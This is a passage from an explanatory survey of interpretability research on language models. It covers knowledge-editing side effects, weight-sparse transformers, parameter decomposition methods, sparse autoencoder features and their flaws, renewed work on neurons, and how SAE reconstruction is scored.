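It isn't always clear what else an edit should change, however. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 award for most valuable basketball player to Reggie Miller. Should the model also believe that Miller played for Jordan's team, or that Jordan's team missed the finals? A false statement can be reconciled with other facts in several ways, so tests of ripple effects are most informative where a consequence follows strictly, as with siblings.

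An edit can also change facts it was not meant to change. To study how, Nishi and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, with relations such as "two places clockwise". The model's activations reproduced the rings. After a ROME edit moved one entity to a new place, the rings became distorted and sometimes fell apart, and the model made mistakes about other entities. Longer moves caused more damage. They saw similar distortions when they edited facts about the days of the week in Llama and Mamba models. They propose that this distortion explains the side effects of editing, though most of their evidence comes from the artificial world.

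### Repeated edits and editing in 2026

The damage accumulates when researchers edit the same model repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues applied up to 1,000 ROME edits in sequence to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily and the models slowly lost earlier edits. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit erased almost all the earlier ones, made new edits fail, and left the model unable to do simple tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. Such *disabling edits* moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

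Yang and colleagues used a corrected version of ROME, because the original computed its keys inconsistently, but the results were no better. After 1,000 consecutive edits with ROME or MEMIT, the models gave the edited answer in at most 0.2 per cent of cases. A constrained form of fine-tuning averaged about 40 per cent over three models, though it also damaged answers to unrelated questions. On Llama-3-8b, where fine-tuning reached only 23 per cent, they also tried larger batches. MEMIT improved when it edited all the facts in one batch, but neither MEMIT nor fine-tuning reached 30 per cent for 1,000 facts at any batch size. MEMIT's score of 98.9 per cent for 10,000 facts doesn't contradict this, because that test only compared the probabilities of two answers.

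In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues judge that the newer methods AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026) have largely reduced the side effects of ROME and MEMIT and made edits more effective. AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions in which the keys of other facts have almost no component. In the two-entry example, adding [[0, 2], [0, 0]] would also return (3, 1) for k*, and it would leave the value for the common key (1, 0) unchanged. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, from October 2026, still uses the older MEMIT as its representative method.

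Better edits strengthen the claim that editing works, and fewer side effects make it more plausible that an edit changes only what it should, but neither is evidence of where the model stored the original fact. Youssef and colleagues found that their method for reversing edits also works on AlphaEdit, so the original answer can still be recovered after at least some of its edits. Barez and colleagues recommend treating localisation as a starting point, because transformers can store the same information in several places, and a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

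## Explaining single weights and learned weight components

An explanation of a single weight must specify when the weight matters and what it does in those cases. ROME and MEMIT don't provide this, and it is rarely possible in an ordinary model. Researchers have therefore tried training models whose weights are easier to describe and splitting the weights of existing models into better units.

### Why single weights are hard to describe

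A weight in the up-projection matrix U connects one entry of the residual-stream vector h to one neuron. It can have a simple role only if the entry and the neuron both stand for something simple. For the entry, there is little reason to expect this. If Q is any rotation of the vector's axes, then

U h = (U Qᵀ)(Q h)

Rotating h throughout the model and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it changes almost every weight but leaves the outputs the same, apart from complications due to layer normalisation. The equations therefore don't single out any one set of axes for h.

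Neurons are less arbitrary because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but one neuron can still respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a dense model fits the computations of a much larger, sparser network into fewer neurons. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, and then trained a smaller dense MLP to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. A weight attached to such a neuron would affect all of them, so no short description would cover its effects.

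### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI to have few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Rotating the axes of such a model would make the zero weights nonzero, so the training favours particular axes.

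The researchers trained the models on Python code. To test whether the models had become simpler, they chose 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model's performance on the task at a set level. They removed a unit by fixing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same overall performance.

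The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

A circuit this small can yield predictions about how the model will handle new inputs. For example, another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the model failed to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which is some evidence that a finding from a sparse model can carry over to dense models, though only for one behaviour.

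### A rule for when a weight matters

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions that hold across all the text a model was trained on. Their procedure for one MLP weight is:

1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text, and measure how much the prediction changes at each position.
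2. Collect the positions that account for 90 per cent of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Have a language model write 100 candidate *predicates*. These are short Python functions that return true or false for each position, for instance true if the token is "import" or "from".
4. Score each predicate by restoring the weight only where the predicate is true, and then only where it is false.

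The scores use the model's loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Let L₀ be the original loss, L₁ the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, and L_true and L_false the losses when the weight is restored only where the predicate is true or false. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_false − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

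Suppose ablating a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the predicate is true leaves 0.0001 of that increase, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best predicate scores at least 0.75. The predicate must also be true at no more than half of all positions, because restoring a weight nearly everywhere would always recover nearly all of its effect. A random predicate that is true at half the positions would score about 0.5.

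The best of 100 candidates may score well by chance, so the researchers retested the chosen predicate on text that the language model hadn't seen. In the strictest test, the average score over ten further samples had to pass reliably. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. Drori's two models have the same architecture and were trained on simple stories, while Pythia-70m is an ordinary small model trained on general text.

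| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the share for sparse models as 12 to 31 per cent, which is higher than the strictest test supports. Using a different language model to write the predicates also changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The difference between sparse and dense models is therefore better established than any single percentage.

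Some explanations fail because the form of the predicates can't express what a weight does. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit lowers the probability of a closing mark inside an open string. The best predicate that used only the current token scored −0.98, but one that could also use up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83. Even this form would fail to describe a weight that depends on the subject of a sentence, even if the weight's role were clear.

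A neuron from Drori's sparse model shows the clearest benefit of explaining such small units. It is most active on "announced", "whispered" and "said", so an explanation of the whole neuron would label it a detector of speech verbs. It has 86 nonzero input weights, of which 20 have measurable effects. Six of these are positive and matter on speech verbs. Three negative weights lower the activation, mainly on mental verbs such as "thought", "believed" and "understood". The neuron therefore separates speaking from thinking, which the label "speech verbs" omits. Seven more weights respond to commas and full stops. One weight in the account, which seems to respond to "would" and "could", failed the test with a recovery of only 0.27.

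A predicate describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes. Gao and colleagues call their sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". For a fixed total number of weights, more zeros make the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but the researchers couldn't go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They also began training sparse models as stand-ins for existing dense ones, adding networks that translate between the two models' activations at each layer, but they describe those results as preliminary.

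### Splitting a matrix into rank-one parts

The second approach is to look for better units within the trained model's weights without changing the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). It builds on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), two methods from 2025 that researchers had tried mainly on toy models.

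VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, like ROME's update. Applied to an input x, it gives (v · x)u, which is u scaled by how far x extends along the direction v. Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. W can have more parts than rows or columns, so infinitely many sums would equal it. VPD searches for a sum in which the model needs few parts on any given input.

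To find it, VPD trains a second network that gives every part a *causal importance* g at each token position, from 0 (the model doesn't need the part here) to 1 (it does). Training pushes these values down. It also multiplies each part by

mask = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1, and penalises changes in the model's output. A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. A part with g = 0 can have any strength from none to full, and the output should stay about the same for every combination of such choices.

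Removing all the unneeded parts together would be a much weaker test. Suppose one part adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle" and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unnecessary, but removing only one changes it by 5. A lookup table with a separate part for every training text, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone, would also pass the weaker test. Its parts would explain nothing about how the model works. It would fail the stricter test, because switching the parts for other texts back on would disturb the output.

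### Random and adversarial ablation

Nobody can test every combination, so SPD draws the values of r at random. VPD does this too, but it also uses gradient ascent to search for the values that change the output most. The random test and the search can give very different results. Suppose 10,000 parts judged unneeded each change a logit by 0.01, half raising it and half lowering it. Removing a random half typically changes the logit by about 0.5, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the 5,000 that lower the logit raises it by 50.

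The example also shows how adversarial ablation can be too strict. The parts might contribute only harmless noise, and no one editing the model would happen to remove exactly those 5,000. VPD makes the search use the same choices for every text in a batch so that it finds systematic faults rather than the noise on one input. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness a decomposition needs, but they suggest considering the combinations that someone might realistically remove.

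On actual prompts, how large an explanation seems to be can depend on the test. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied can predict "her" after "The princess lost" using just six parts, if every other part is removed. But when an adversarial search restored some of the others, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six-part circuit leaves out the parts that stop the model from predicting something else. A circuit selected with random ablation had 14 parts and failed the adversarial test just as badly, while one selected to withstand adversarial ablation kept 150.

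### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were ever important, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token position. The model's loss was 2.71 originally, 2.84 when the unneeded parts were ablated at random, and 2.94 when they were all removed. These differences are larger than they look, because the original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training computation.

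Adversarial ablation changed the output more. The KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore changes the output completely, so the decomposition meets its own standard only when the search is weak.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the parts to edit the model by hand. One part, in an MLP down-projection, was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced the direction it wrote with one that favours the token "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Unlike with ROME, they chose what to change by looking at what the part did.

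They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way of training a small change to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers chose a task for which the model had unusually specialised parts, so the experiment shows that such an edit is possible, but not that it is the best way to change a model.

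For the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than conventionally trained *transcoders*, networks that stand in for MLP layers and compute their outputs using a few active latents. VPD lost this advantage when the transcoders were trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, rather than on the output of each layer. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when each received the original model's activations, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42.

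VPD's advantage was stability. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one instead received activations that earlier ones had already altered, while VPD's results hardly changed. VPD's parts come from the model's own weights, whereas a transcoder can learn a different computation that works only under its training conditions. VPD also kept using about the same number of parts when it had room for more, so it seems to avoid feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries break one feature into several. But it was less consistent across random seeds than ordinary single-layer transcoders. The directions its parts read and wrote had average similarities of about 0.5 to their closest matches in another training run, compared with 0.81 for the transcoders.

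### Tying weight components to features

VPD learns from the final output, so its training signal has to pass through every later layer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) proposed a more local method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). ASPD also uses rank-one components, but it pairs each one with a residual-stream feature, and the component is active only when that feature is.

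A shared encoder computes the features from the residual stream and keeps only a few active. Training requires the features to rebuild the residual-stream vector, as in a sparse autoencoder, and the active components to rebuild the output of the matrix:

W x ≈ Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise. For matrices that read from the residual stream, the features come from before the matrix, so they describe when a component acts on its input. For the matrix that writes the attention output, they come from after it, so they describe what the component writes.

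In Qwen-3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix, the attention output matrix of layer 17. They compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder whose latents they treated as weight components:

| Test | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found | 57% | 60% | 22% | 20% |
| Match between component and feature | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0 |
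| Precision of edits, one target | 6.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Precision of edits, one or more targets | 11.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the first test, a language model was given four texts on which a component was active and one from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. The second test compared each component's meaning with the meaning of the output feature it affected most, using features from a separately trained sparse autoencoder. In the last two tests, the researchers removed the components that most affected chosen features and measured how much of the resulting change fell on those features, compared with removing random components.

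ASPD's edits were much more precise than random ones, but when an edit targeted one feature, only about 5 per cent of the total change in features fell on it. The tests measured changes in features, not in what the model wrote. The transcoder did as well as ASPD on the first two tests, so those results don't depend on ASPD's pairing of components with residual-stream features. VPD's poor results may partly reflect how Cao and colleagues set it up, though none of the several variants they tried came close to ASPD on this model.

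### The gap to leading models

Cao and colleagues decomposed only one complete model, GPT-2 small, which has 72 matrices and gave 442,368 components. This let them follow information from one component to another. In the layer-7 MLP, for example, a component active on names such as NBC and Fox passes information to one active on news in general. They haven't done this for Qwen-3-8B, where a single matrix can't show how components in different layers work together.

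ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements: that the parts add up to the original matrix, and that ablating any combination of unneeded parts preserves the output. Adding versions of these requirements to the transcoder made most of its results worse. Cao and colleagues still think the ablation requirement could be valuable, because without it there is less reason to expect that removing one component will leave the others working as before. That requirement, the stricter of the two, has been applied to a complete model of 67 million parameters, but ASPD, which reached eight billion parameters, was trained without it.

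Another obstacle is the size of the network that predicts causal importance for VPD. Its transformer layers alone have about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the whole model it helps to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that scaling further will require better versions of this network and of the adversarial search. Their circuits show how strongly the important parts influence one another but not what the nonlinearities compute from them, so even a complete list of those parts would not fully explain the model.

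## Extracting and naming residual-stream features

ASPD has to learn the residual-stream features that it pairs with weight components, because the entries of the residual stream depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Researchers look for meaningful directions instead, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the directions they find depend on how they train the SAE.

### Why features might be directions

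According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. The success of simple probes is some evidence for this, but the Othello model provides stronger evidence. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) recounts that Neel Nanda showed researchers could edit the model's linear representations of the board as well as read them.

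Some features need more than one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Engels and colleagues that a group of GPT-2 latents traces out a cycle on the names of weekdays. Suppose a model placed the days evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday would be at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone couldn't distinguish them. Moving forward a day would rotate the point by about 51 degrees, changing both coordinates. Several latents together can reconstruct such a circle, but a label for any one of them wouldn't describe it.

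Superposition, introduced earlier for neurons, would also let the residual stream represent more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere, but this causes little error if few features are present at once. For example, three features can be represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are both present with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of those two features appears at half its true strength.

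Small models do learn such arrangements. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a network had to store 400 features with 30 neurons. When many features were present at once, it stored 30 features, one per neuron, and left out the rest. As features became rarer, it packed four into three neurons, or three into two, as in the triangle above.

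For full-sized models the evidence is less direct. Much of it consists of neurons that respond to unrelated things, and superposition is only one possible cause of this. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists others. For example, two features at right angles could each lie halfway between two neurons' axes, so that both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

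### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE searches for directions by assuming that each activation vector is a sum of a few entries from a long list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied this idea to the residual streams of small open models. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose a layer and a corpus. Leask and colleagues, for instance, used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and 300 million tokens of web text.
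2. Run the language model on the corpus and record its residual-stream vectors x.
3. Encode each vector as a longer list of latent activations, most of them zero: f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
4. Decode the list back into a vector: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
5. Adjust the SAE's weights to make the following loss small, leaving the language model unchanged:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, and the latent's activation f is the amount of that direction in the rebuilt vector. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the activations. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

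Raising the sparsity setting λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction of x less accurate. It also makes the activations too small. If x is a times a single latent's direction, and that latent has activation f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. TopK SAEs avoid this penalty by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero, but they use the same number of latents for simple and complicated tokens. Later variants let the number vary.

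The dictionary size m is a separate choice. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer with the same sparsity penalty, including these five:

| Latents in the dictionary | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Beyond the smallest sizes, a larger dictionary hardly changes how many latents are active on a token. It gives the SAE more specific directions, so the same number of latents can reconstruct the vector more accurately. The gains shrink as the dictionary grows, however, and the largest of these SAEs has about 151 million weights, more than GPT-2 small itself.

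### Naming the latents

The directions found in training have no names, and tens of thousands of latents are too many to label by hand, so Cunningham and colleagues used a method that OpenAI had developed for neurons. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description. Given only this description, the model then predicts how active the latent will be on each token of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

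The first five latents in one dictionary, in an arbitrary order, show how much the quality of the names varies:

| Description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by or on something | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

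A latent can score low because it has no simple meaning or because the language model described it badly. In the first layers, SAE latents scored well above random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later latents may be more complex, and that a latent is often better described by its effect on the output than by the text that activates it.

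The scoring method also rewards descriptions that are only roughly right. One latent in the study is active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly makes the token "s" less likely to follow, as in "let's". The name "apostrophes" would be too broad, because this latent misses some apostrophes and other latents respond to the ones in "I'll" and "don't". Someone who reads only the passages on which a latent is most active won't see the cases it misses.

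### Splitting and absorption

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well a latent matches its name. Precision is the share of the latent's activations where the named property is present, and recall is the share of the property's occurrences where the latent is active. Chanin and colleagues measured both for an easily checked property, the first letter of a token. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's open model Gemma 2 2B.

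One sparse autoencoder had two latents for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase, which is an example of feature splitting. Either latent alone would have low recall for "starts with L", but together they cover it well. Splitting is therefore mostly a difference in granularity, and the finer latents may even be more useful.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a text contains 100 words that begin with L, and 20 of them are "lion". One latent is active on the other 80 and on nothing else, so anyone who reads its activations will call it "starts with L". It is inactive on "lion" because a separate "lion" latent is active there and also supplies the first-letter information. The first latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 80/100 = 0.80.

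The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement. Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors for the features "starts with L" and "lion", and let the word "lion" have the vector s + t. An SAE with one latent for each direction uses both, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. An SAE whose "lion" latent points along (s + t)/√2 uses only that latent, with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty every time "lion" appears. It does no worse on other words, because the word "lion" always starts with L, so t never appears without s.

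Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, the first feature's latent absorbed the second's direction.

In a real SAE for layer 3, the latent for "starts with S" did not activate on the token "short". A latent that seemed to represent only the word "short" activated instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with that of a probe for the letter S, about a fifth as much as the "starts with S" latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much information about the letter. Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had little effect after the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent.

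Ablating the "starts with S" latent would therefore be a misleading test of whether the model uses the first letter of "short", because the latent is already inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on three language models, and more of it in wider and sparser ones, so choosing another SAE doesn't solve the problem. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, and no first-letter latent matched the probe.

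### Dictionary size and the random seed

Splitting and absorption would matter less if a large enough SAE found the model's own list of features. Leask and colleagues call such a list *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made up of units that can't be divided further. They designed two experiments to test whether SAEs converge on one.

The first, *SAE stitching*, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the stitched SAE now represents it twice, so the researchers swap the latent with its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort the latents by how similar their directions are, with a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2.

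Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE for GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart among the smallest SAE's 768. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure". Where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some features entirely, which feature splitting alone would not explain.

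The second experiment tested whether the extra latents in larger dictionaries were simple. If they were, larger dictionaries might still be closer to canonical. A *meta-SAE* is trained on another SAE's directions and rebuilds each one from a few *meta-latents*. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE, and it used an average of four meta-latents per direction. It divided a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words with a capital E, and the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

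GPT-4o-mini, given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, picked the latent out of five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the meta-SAE accounts for only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions. The "Einstein" latent may well have a component unique to Einstein, and the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-2 builds the concept from these parts.

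Leask and colleagues use an example to show how the sparsity objective can favour compound units. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, would cover every combination, with two active for a blue square. Nine latents, one for each combination, would need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger set even if colour and shape are independent in the model. They conclude that no single dictionary size is right and recommend trying several for the task at hand. They studied two language models and did not test very large SAEs.

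Even with the size fixed, the list isn't unique. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents of each pair one to one and counted a latent as shared if its direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's. With text from a public corpus called the Pile, the shares were:

| Language model | Latents shared by two seeds |
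|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% |

Cho and colleagues trained each SAE on only 100 to 150 million tokens, and longer training might raise the match rates for the larger models. But about nine in ten latents from one Llama 8B dictionary had no close match in the other. A researcher who reports that the model has a feature for some concept should at least check whether the feature also appears in an SAE trained with a second seed.

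The share also depends on the training corpus. For Pythia 2.8B, an open model without instruction training, it was 29 per cent when the SAEs were trained on text the model had generated and 13 per cent when they were trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to FLAN being out-of-distribution for the model. They had hoped self-generated text would also beat ordinary web text, but the Pile gave slightly more stable results for all five models in the table.

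### The return to neurons

These problems have revived interest in the MLP neurons that SAEs were supposed to replace. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped start the OpenAI project that developed automated naming. In 2023 that project rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) also concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand.

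In newer models a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, so Cammarata counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons' roles expanding during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

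Whether that neuron has one function or three depends partly on how one defines a function, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages change with such definitions and with how many weak activations one includes. Korznikov and colleagues produced superposition in neurons by forcing it on a small model, so their result doesn't establish what ordinary training does to a large one.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neuron descriptions more formally in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a neuron's description, a language model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule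 out than text on a related subject. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in two unrelated prompts, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both, it makes the token "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the evangelist in the second. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

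That figure measures something different from the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, so the two don't conflict. It suggests that names based only on activating text had made neurons look less coherent than they are. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact. In practical tests reported in their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

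Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are copies of single neurons. The rest varied with the random seed, but many represented interpretable concepts that the neurons did not.

Others have questioned how far Goodfire's results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons in total. An explanation made of neurons could therefore grow longer with model size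 even if every neuron were easy to name. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results were based on and proposed harder ones, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

The residual stream has no natural set of axes, because no nonlinearity acts on its entries separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

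Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so each neuron has its own direction there. GPT-J has 458,752 of these neurons (28 layers of 16,384), and their directions share 4,096 dimensions with everything that attention adds. A researcher can record what each neuron contributed during a run, but the next layer receives only the sum. Infinitely many combinations of those directions would produce the same vector, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) selects one on the assumption that few directions are active at once.

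## Testing residual-stream features

The directions that an SAE selects still need testing. Suppose an SAE has a latent labelled "places in Seattle", and a researcher explains GPT's answer about the Space Needle by this latent's activity at "le". The explanation combines four claims:

1. *Reconstruction:* the dictionary rebuilds the activations. If the SAE's output replaces the original vectors, the model's predictions should barely change.
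2. *Label:* the label describes when the latent is active. Someone who knows only the label should be able to predict the latent's activity on new text.
3. *Concept match:* the latent is active on most mentions of places in Seattle and on little else.
4. *Use:* the model relies on the latent's direction. Lowering its amount at "le" should make "Seattle" less likely.

A latent's label is easy to confuse with its concept match. If a latent is active only on the Space Needle and ferries, the label "the Space Needle and ferries" would be accurate, but the latent would still miss Pike Place Market. Researchers test a label by starting from a latent and looking for words that fit it, whereas they test a concept match by starting from a concept and looking for a latent.

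### Loss recovered

Researchers usually test reconstruction by splicing the SAE into the model. They run the model on the same text three times: normally, with the SAE's output in place of the vectors at one layer, and with zeros in their place. If L is the loss in each run,

loss recovered = (L with zeros − L with SAE) / (L with zeros − L normally)

With invented losses of 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the SAE and 12.0 with zeros, the score is 8.8/9.0, or 97.8 per cent.

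The score is so high mainly because the baseline is weak. Giving every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability produces a loss of 10.8, so a model with a loss of 12.0 does worse than uniform guessing. An SAE that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still score 13 per cent.

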